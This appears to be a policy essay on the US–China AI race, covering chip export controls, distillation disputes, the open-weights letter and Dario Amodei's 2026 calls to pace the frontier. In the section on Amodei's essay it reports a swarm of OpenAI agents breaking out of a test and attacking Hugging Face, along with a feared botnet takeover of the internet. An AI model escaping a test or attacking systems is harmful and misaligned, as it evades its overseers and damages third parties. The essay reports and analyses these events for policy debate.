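A lead over China also does not give an American company a lead over its domestic competitors. If Anthropic stopped for six months while OpenAI and Google continued, it would lose its position among American companies, so someone would have to make them all stop together. Amodei addressed this problem in September 2026, when he called for a slowdown.

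### Why Anthropic cares most about chips

Amodei (2025) argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chips mattered as much as ever. He was responding to DeepSeek's R1 model, which in January 2025 seemed to show that a Chinese company could nearly match American models at a fraction of the cost, and so that chips might no longer matter much.

He started from the scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at most tasks as developers train them with more computing power. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. But a better model is worth so much that they spend the same money or more to train a stronger one. American companies would soon use DeepSeek's techniques too, he argued, and whoever had more chips would still come out ahead.

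Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many, both countries would have such AI, and China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips, some bought before a ban and some probably smuggled. Amodei argued that smugglers could hide tens of thousands of chips but not millions.

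*Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that China might steal the finished model, but adds that it would probably lack the chips to run the model on a competitive scale. Amodei's conclusion would then still hold, but it would depend on the need for chips to run models, which he had not stressed.

Chhabra (2025) made the case to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He called access to chips, and to the tools for making them, the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" is important to the argument because Washington can refuse an export licence but can do little about China's other advantages. By his own account, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States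 added, and has far more science and engineering graduates and more than twice the manufacturing base.

Chhabra testified that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them. China struggles to make advanced chips in quantity because it lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export rules bar it from selling them to China.

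Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That ratio could halve without Huawei producing less, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. Anthropic wants the US government to act on this advantage and secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Aschenbrenner did not think chips would hold China back. China could already make chips at the 7-nanometre level, about two generations behind the best, and he judged that good enough. Huawei's chip gave perhaps a half or a third as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia equivalent. He expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would, and China builds generating capacity faster. His greatest fear was that Chinese spies could steal algorithms and whole models from poorly guarded American companies. He did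 say that nobody knew how many chips China could produce. The Huawei estimate suggests far too few, which favours Amodei, though no chip rule addresses the danger of theft.

### The case for selling

At a trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He argued that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips. Programmers who used to write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would learn to write for Huawei's instead. After some years Huawei would be able to sell a complete alternative to the rest of the world, and the United States would have lost the customers and whatever leverage it had over them.

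Lisa Su of AMD makes a milder case for sales than Nvidia does, since she accepts controls on the most advanced chips. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that opposed stronger controls, has members such as Amazon and Microsoft that want to build data centres around the world without needing permission.

Some Trump administration officials adopted the theory. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to make Chinese developers "reliant on US technological infrastructure", according to an article in NUS BizBeat, a National University of Singapore publication. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made a similar argument.

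The plan can work if Huawei could make more chips but lacks buyers, because each Nvidia chip sold in China would then take an order from Huawei and slow it down. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's sales take no orders from it and only add to China's computing power.

Most of the evidence points to a shortage of supply. In September 2025 Huawei announced a cluster of more than 520,000 new chips for 2026. Shakeel Hashim noted in Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* that such chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei had been relying on a stockpile of foreign memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected Huawei's Chinese memory supplier to make enough in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's existing chips. The new chips use different memory, so the figures are not directly comparable, but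 the cluster alone would seem to need more memory than the whole country could supply. Meanwhile, China was asking the United States to relax its controls on memory.

Sacks read the same week's announcements differently. "The message is clear: China is not desperate for our chips," he wrote. This conflicts with Lutnick's plan, because a country that can do without American chips will not become dependent on them. Hashim suspected that China was feigning indifference before a call between Trump and Xi Jinping so that the United States would offer something better than the chips already on sale.

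Chhabra told the senators that China would never let itself become dependent on American chips. Its leaders follow a policy called "dual circulation", which aims to free China from foreign inputs while other countries come to rely on Chinese ones. They would buy American chips only until their own were good enough. Anthropic adds that China's big chip programmes started years before the controls, so the controls cannot have created its ambition to make its own chips. That is true of the government, but the controls did give private companies a reason to use Chinese chips. Alibaba had little reason to accept a worse chip from Huawei while it could buy Nvidia's.

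Anthropic has another reply in its 2028 paper, which imagines a future in which China has nearly caught up. Chinese companies meet their needs at home with American chips, some licensed and some smuggled, which frees Huawei to export its older chips to poorer countries. In that case, American companies would lose sales elsewhere by selling to China, and doing so would look like a mistake even to Sriram Krishnan, who measures success by market share.

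The best objection to denial is that AI may be slow to affect national power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, pointed out in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 had become 2028 in Anthropic's later paper. Ding has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread and found that electricity took decades to change armies. If AI takes even ten years to affect national power, the controls gain the United States little in the meantime, and China has ten years to build a supply chain that American rules cannot restrict.

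Anthropic expects military uses to arrive within weeks of a new model. Its best evidence comes from software security. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Ding replied that the episode also showed how well hardened much of their software already was. The example shows a new model changing important work within a month, which electricity never did, though it doesn't show that armies would adopt one as quickly. Someone who expects decisive AI by 2028 has good reason to hold back the chips now, while someone who expects it in 2040 has more reason to worry about what Huawei will be selling by then.

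### The H20 and the H200

The American government has tried both policies in quick succession. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within the earlier limits. It is weak for training, but its fast memory makes it useful for running finished models. The H200 has more than six times the H20's rated processing power.

| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for H20 sales to China | Sales stop |
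| July 2025 | The government reverses course on the H20 | Nvidia may apply for licences and expects to get them |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to share revenue | The government takes 15 per cent of what they earn from these chips in China |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales | Approved customers only, and the government takes 25 per cent |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department writes the H200 policy into its rules | Case-by-case review, independent testing in the United States, and a cap on China's volume at half of American sales |

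The H20 ban left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for chips it could no longer sell. Huang then travelled between Washington and Beijing and, according to NUS BizBeat, helped persuade the administration to reverse it. But China had also restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and this probably helped him. If Trump gave up the ban to get minerals, officials may have come up with Lutnick's theory about dependence afterwards to explain the decision.

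The revenue share is hard to justify on either side's reasoning. A chip that would help China's army helps it just as much after Nvidia has paid 15 per cent to the Treasury, and the government has no security reason to restrict a chip that would not. The payment does change the government's own incentives, because officials who should judge licences on security grounds now bring in money by approving them.

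Chhabra had asked the Senate to resist sales of "H200-class chips", and warned that allowing them would be remembered as a mistake comparable to China's admission to the World Trade Organization. Trump allowed the sales six days later. He still barred the sale of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, to China, so American policy ended up closer to Su's position than to Amodei's.

However, an American licence does not guarantee a sale. In September 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told companies not to buy another of Nvidia's permitted chips, the RTX Pro 6000D. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, argued against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips, Axios reported. By July, US lawmakers were advancing bills to tighten the rules on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Amodei was still asking the government to block all sales of powerful chips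 to China.

### What the controls did to Chinese developers

Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. In May 2026 the Commerce Department judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, in line with Chhabra's estimate of six to nine months. Neither estimate shows whether China would have been behind without the controls, or by how much.

Anthropic's May paper quotes leaders of top Chinese developers who name the shortage of chips as a main obstacle and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of a supply of American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to say this, and Anthropic chose which remarks to quote. Still, a company that had found a way around the shortage would be more likely to boast about it to investors.

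The controls also leak. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5bn worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the law covers the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. China's progress is therefore a poor test of what full denial would do. Anthropic takes the leaks as a reason to close the loopholes, but they might equally be a sign that nobody can.

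Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) raised the possibility, within days of the release of R1, that scarcity had made Chinese developers better engineers. DeepSeek had trained R1 and its predecessor V3 on the H800, a chip made to comply with the first controls, and had used it very efficiently. Amodei denied that scarcity was the main cause of this efficiency, writing that DeepSeek had a fairly large number of chips and very talented staff. Anthropic later added that researchers need computing power to discover efficient methods, since they find them by running experiments.

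*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. It tracked how often programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, "forked" language-model projects, or copied them to modify. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China (about one extra copy every seven weeks) and by 0.012 for American ones (about one every year and a half). The difference was greatest around new export controls. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models to run on weaker hardware.

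The controls are one of several possible causes. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls, and OpenAI does not offer it in China, so Chinese programmers had a separate reason to work with open models. Beijing had also been promoting open-source software since long before 2022. Jin and colleagues therefore claim only an association. Forks also measure interest in a project rather than its quality.

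Even so, the pattern fits the sellers' predictions better than Anthropic's hopes. Cut off from the best hardware, Chinese developers put more effort into models that anyone can run, and those models spread. American and Chinese researchers now use them at similar rates. The controls may well have helped the United States in the contest to build the most capable model, but they may also have helped China compete to have its models widely used.

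### The complaints about distillation

A developer short of chips can save computing power through distillation, which means asking a strong model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Most American companies forbid competitors from doing this, so the developer has to open accounts under false names.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In a later *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Google has also condemned distillation, but Anthropic has complained the loudest. In June 2026 it wrote to the Senate Banking Committee accusing Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its systems, according to CNBC and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). A month later Chhabra told a security conference in Aspen that "virtually all"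 of China's leading developers were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week.

Without distillation, Chhabra said, the United States might be 12 to 18 months ahead. By his estimate, distillation has erased about half the American lead. He is an interested party and did not explain how he reached the figure, so it is best treated as a guess. Amodei was more careful in July, claiming that distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier but not past it. This is plausible, since a developer that learns mostly from another's answers depends on the other to advance first.

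The complaint is harder to sympathise with because American companies have not been strict about their own sources. Ding noted that Anthropic had recently paid $1.5bn to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books. OpenAI had asked the White House to protect its freedom to train on other people's copyrighted work. The companies can answer that using false accounts breaks a contract, while reading a web page does not. That difference is real, but writers may consider it small. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is unclear.

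A broad ban on distillation could also hurt American developers, who routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Start-ups often train their models on the outputs of larger ones with permission. Any law would have to distinguish these uses from theft.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models and cost much less. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Around 20 July reporters learned that the administration was also reviving an effort to ban Chinese models.

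Four days later, 25 companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz were among the first to sign. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

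OpenAI and Google signed the open letter over the weekend, and Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed on the Monday. AMD and Scale AI also signed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was the only leading American developer of closed models that did not sign.

The signatories based their case on a version of the race argument, though the letter never mentions China. They wrote that "America wins the AI era by diffusing it" into factories, hospitals and farms. They asked the government to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and to leave distillation itself alone. OpenAI and Google could sign that request without withdrawing their complaints.

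The Monday after the letter appeared, Amodei published a reply on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he did not want one now. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about the two dangers that worry him most, because a Chinese model trained in secret for the army would not be offered to those businesses, and terrorists would not obey the ban. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

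His remaining disagreement with the signatories was about safety. They argued that open models help defenders because many people can look for flaws and build protections. Amodei thought this could fail badly in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. The signatories' experience comes mostly from software, where a programmer can write a patch in an afternoon, so it is weak evidence about viruses. Amodei did not claim to have settled the question and wanted to decide it by testing models before release.

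### Commercial interests

Nvidia gains from the letter as well as from chip sales, because open models run on its chips no matter who trained them. The sellers answer the charge of self-interest by arguing that their interest and the country's coincide. They say foreign sales fund the research that keeps American chips ahead, and that selling abroad keeps foreign developers on American technology. The research argument is less persuasive for Nvidia, which is large enough to fund a lot of research without sales to China.

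Anthropic responds that it has given up revenue. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest". He did not say how much revenue it cost, and in the same testimony he asked Congress to consider similar limits for the whole sector, which would keep Anthropic's competitors from serving those customers too. Anthropic also stands to gain from chip controls because it buys chips. Amodei supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for scarce chips.

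Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Lawfare reported that he was using his thesis to raise an investment fund when he published *Situational Awareness*.

The open-weights dispute is a small test of Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies like his from competition, but opposed it anyway. That counts in his favour, though most of the industry had already come out against a ban by then, and Anthropic gave up very little by opposing it.

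## The case for slowing down only if China does too

In January 2026 Dario Amodei thought that nobody could slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down, a reversal that Puel (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*. Over the summer more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had made a more cautious request, for the means to slow down if necessary. They argued that competition discouraged any company or country from doing so alone.

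### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

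The call for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Most of the prominent signatories work at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. Eight of the first twenty people listed are from Anthropic, and Amodei is the only chief executive among the twenty. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the project, according to the Thai news service RYT9.

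The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but would like to have the option. This made the statement easy to sign, which probably explains why so many competitors could agree on it. Still, it contrasts with what their employers had told Washington. OpenAI, for example, had presented competition with China as a reason to lift rules, but its chief scientist had now signed a statement that describes competition as the reason nobody can be careful.

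### Amodei's essay

On 12 September Amodei went further. Four days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two other reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

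Both reasons concern the danger of the technology and have nothing to do with China, so the obstacle he had seen in January remained. Much of the essay is an attempt to get round it.

He set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Alongside these steps, he made proposals on chips. A reader could accept what he wanted from the companies, from American law or from policy towards China without accepting the other two.

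He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. This did not mean halting training. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators such as the research group METR the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Evaluators with this access can tell the public whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but the access does not itself slow the company.

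He also wanted companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

Amodei extended Anthropic's earlier case for chip controls on China. He argued that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and should stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. If these measures worked, he expected them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

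*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that any slowdown in democracies must be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed down by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If those projects got away with it, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones.

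### What a verified agreement would change

Take the stag hunt again, with 4 points for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 1 for holding back alone, and with *p* as the chance that the other side holds back. Suppose now that inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing again, which leaves both with 2 points. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + (1 + *d*)(1 − *p*), and racing is worth (3 − *d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice when

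*p* > (1 − *d*)/2.

Verification replaces most of the trust that mutual restraint would otherwise require. If inspectors catch four cheats out of five, a state needs to be only a little over 10% confident that the other will keep its word, compared with 50% without inspectors. Verification helps even if each state would rather race alone than share restraint, which swaps the payoffs of 3 and 4. Each state still does best to answer restraint with restraint, as long as *d*, the chance of catching a cheat, is above one half.

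Nobody has such inspectors for AI. The signatories of the July statement acknowledged this when they asked for help developing the tools. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, recommends drawing on decades of experience with arms control, but that experience may not transfer easily. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but their images can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model. Inspectors would need to get inside, and Amodei's evaluators are a start only in countries that let them in.

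His hopes for a treaty were modest. In a television interview after the essay, according to Shultz, he would grant only that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would be worth having, but it would not slow AI development.

### How much time the lead buys

Without an agreement, a American slowdown can delay new AI capabilities by no more than the country's lead over China, which the Commerce Department put at about eight months in May. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese ones carried on as before, the lead would last sixteen months, and the Americans would reach each new level of capability up to eight months later than they otherwise would have. At a quarter of the speed, they would use up the lead sooner, and the maximum delay would still be eight months.

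The true limit may be somewhat higher, because an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they make part of their progress by distilling American models.

Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The US lead over China is roughly six to nine months by the American estimates. He expected chip controls to widen that lead over three to five years, but the swarm he feared might be possible within one year. The controls would therefore come too late for the danger that prompted his essay, whatever their effect on later dangers. This makes an agreement with China more urgent than its place as the third step suggests.

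Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, thinks even two years would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

### Can the United States seek a deal and a bigger lead?

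The argument that chip controls can help bring about a mutual slowdown goes back to Amodei's "entente strategy" of 2024. If China expects to lose the race, it has a reason to accept a deal that ends it. If China is short of chips, it also has less capacity to cheat, which should make Washington more willing to trust its promises. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits that it can verify.

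That trade is possible only if Washington is willing to sell the chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei wanted talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would then be accepting limits on its AI while the chip controls stayed, and the United States would be offering a slowdown no longer than its lead. On those terms, China would in effect be agreeing to stay in second place. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that the position was contradictory, and China's commerce ministry saw it as a bid for technological hegemony.

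The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to this objection. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but meant to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb three years later. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. A state that is behind may prefer to catch up before negotiating. AI may differ, because a model that escapes control endangers its own makers, so China could want a slowdown even while behind. But someone would have to persuade China's leaders of that danger, which is harder while announcing a plan to hold them back.

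A larger American lead could also frighten China into acting. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but argues that an overwhelming American advantage might look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before such an advantage became permanent.

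The two aims are therefore compatible if chip controls are temporary and the US government says what would end them. They conflict if the controls are meant to last regardless of what China agrees to, and Amodei leans toward such controls in his essays. Small agreements are still possible when the aims conflict. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. But a hotline doesn't reduce either country's capabilities, so it is weak evidence that they could agree on a limit that does.

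The historian Hal Brands reached a view close to Amodei's from the conservative side. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), he argued that if Washington thinks of pausing, it must get serious about ensuring "reciprocal Chinese restraint." Lifland instead wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for a deal. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

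A pause would be a more convincing signal than an essay because it requires a sacrifice. But it would use up the lead while diplomats talked, and eight months is a short time to negotiate a treaty when nobody has yet worked out how to do the inspections.

### The other chief executives

Three other AI leaders broadly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to Axios's timeline, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. on a Saturday. An hour later, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

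Altman promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators on the same terms. He also told Fortune that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Forgoing a 2026 listing is a real sacrifice, while Musk offered only three words of agreement. His agreement is a poor guide to what he will do, because he signed a public letter calling for a pause in 2023 and launched his own AI company a few months later.

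*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared. His company, Nvidia, would probably sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down.

Self-interest could also explain the other side. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's attack on the commercial race but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that leaves everyone's position unchanged benefits whoever is ahead. China has as much reason to suspect the United States of this motive as Anthropic's competitors have to suspect Anthropic. Altman's agreement is some evidence against the charge that the plan merely protects Anthropic, since OpenAI was the competitor with the most to lose from a freeze.

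### The race argument turned against the companies

Donald Trump rejected the plan while visiting Ireland, saying it would give China a competitive advantage. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that on 14 September Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the plan by 17 September.

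Trump's charge does not account for Amodei's condition that the slowdown stop before the lead runs out. A stronger version of the charge would be that nobody can measure the lead well enough to apply that condition. Anthropic's own estimate in July ranged from six to nine months, so a country that slowed by eight months could lose its lead if the true figure were six.

The administration and Amodei were closer on the danger from China than their quarrel suggests. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agreed with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. In May, Bessent had also announced the planned safety protocol with China, so an official can evidently hold that view and still talk to China. But by endorsing it, Amodei had agreed with the premise of the critics' best argument against the slowdown.

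Conservative commentators used it at once. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial, argued that cooperating with China on a global pace would mean "ceding the American edge". It also endorsed a post by David Sacks, now chairman of Trump's council of science advisers, who told Amodei to stop if he wanted to and to quit pretending that he needed permission. It ended by telling the industry's leaders to "shut up and code". The warning about China is hard to reconcile with the endorsement of Sacks's post, because if a slowdown gives China the edge, it does so whether or not the companies ask permission.

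Sacks argued that after the Hugging Face attack, trading some power for reliability was good business. Companies whose models cause a damaging cyberattack face huge liability claims, and customers want models that behave predictably. He may be right about attacks whose damage a company can pay for. But a botnet that takes over the internet could do more damage than any company could compensate, so the prospect of a lawsuit would be a weak deterrent.

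Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, offered the most developed version of the race argument. He agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins, and thought winning meant either reaching superintelligence first or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thought the plan threatened both. Downloads of the Chinese open model Qwen had reached three billion in six months, and Leavy argued that inspections and tests before release would stop American open models from competing. His point about open models is somewhat persuasive, but he treats a test before release as a ban, when it would block only models that fail.

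An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accused Anthropic of using export controls as a "rhetorical cudgel" to push for wider rules that would entrench its position. The companies were badly placed to complain about such criticism, because they had spent three years telling Washington that a wrong step could hand China the lead in AI, and their critics could use the same argument against them.

### The antitrust problem

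American law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on agreements to limit output. A promise among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to improve their models more slowly could look very much like an agreement to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court said that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

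Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies talk about safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Sacks called the idea a request to suspend the law "so you can form a cartel". His suspicion is reasonable for a broad waiver, since companies that may discuss how fast to release models could easily end up discussing prices. A waiver limited to safety tests and the pace of research, with officials present, would carry less of that risk.

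When companies agree in public, people can easily suspect a private agreement. Mok thought the replies to Amodei's essay "almost seem coordinated". But public posts are weak evidence of a secret bargain, particularly since Musk's contained no promise. Companies may reach the same conclusion separately, and they can lawfully ask the government for rules.

Legislation would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need to agree with each other. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Such a law could end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would not change their race with DeepSeek and Alibaba.

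### A pause on one condition

Anthropic also took a small step towards the speed limit on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. Even if each waiting period delayed Anthropic by the full 14 days, each delay would be less than a tenth of a six-month lead over China. Anthropic called the offer an experiment, and it suggests how little the company thinks it can slow down while its competitors carry on.

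In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". About a week later he said he would support a pause, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are hard to reconcile completely, because a verified freeze addresses only the first of the three reasons he had given against a pause: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely.

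Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who campaign for a pause also want it to be mutual, and that the group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would also sign. The campaigners make the treaty their main demand, whereas Amodei makes it a condition for slowing down. That condition lets China block any American pause by refusing to sign, and it lets someone who never expects a treaty support a pause without giving anything up.

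## The case that the race was promoted by those who profit from it

AI companies disagree about chips, safety rules and whether to slow down, but nearly all tell Washington that the United States is in a race with China. Critics say the companies and their investors did much to spread this belief because they profited from it. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, makes this case most fully. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of AI. Liu is a journalist who drew on the paper for her Transformer article about how Silicon Valley sold Washington the idea of an AI race.

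The critics compare what executives said in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings with what the speakers stood to gain. The executives' requests included export controls, military contracts, a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, faster construction of data centres, looser copyright and the defeat of state safety laws. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Liu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

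### From a race to AGI to a race for diffusion

Liu dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, which described a contest at least as important as the space race.

During Joe Biden's presidency, AGI became the goal of the race, and three ideas about it spread among officials: that it was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The ideas are much more powerful together than separately. If AGI came gradually, a country that was behind would have time to catch up, and if it brought no lasting dominance, catching up late would do little harm. Someone who believes all three will think a lead of a few months could be decisive, and will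 accept almost any sacrifice to keep advanced chips out of China.

Several of Donald Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks redefined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which made selling chips abroad a way to win. The government still said it was in a race, but its goal and much of its policy had changed.

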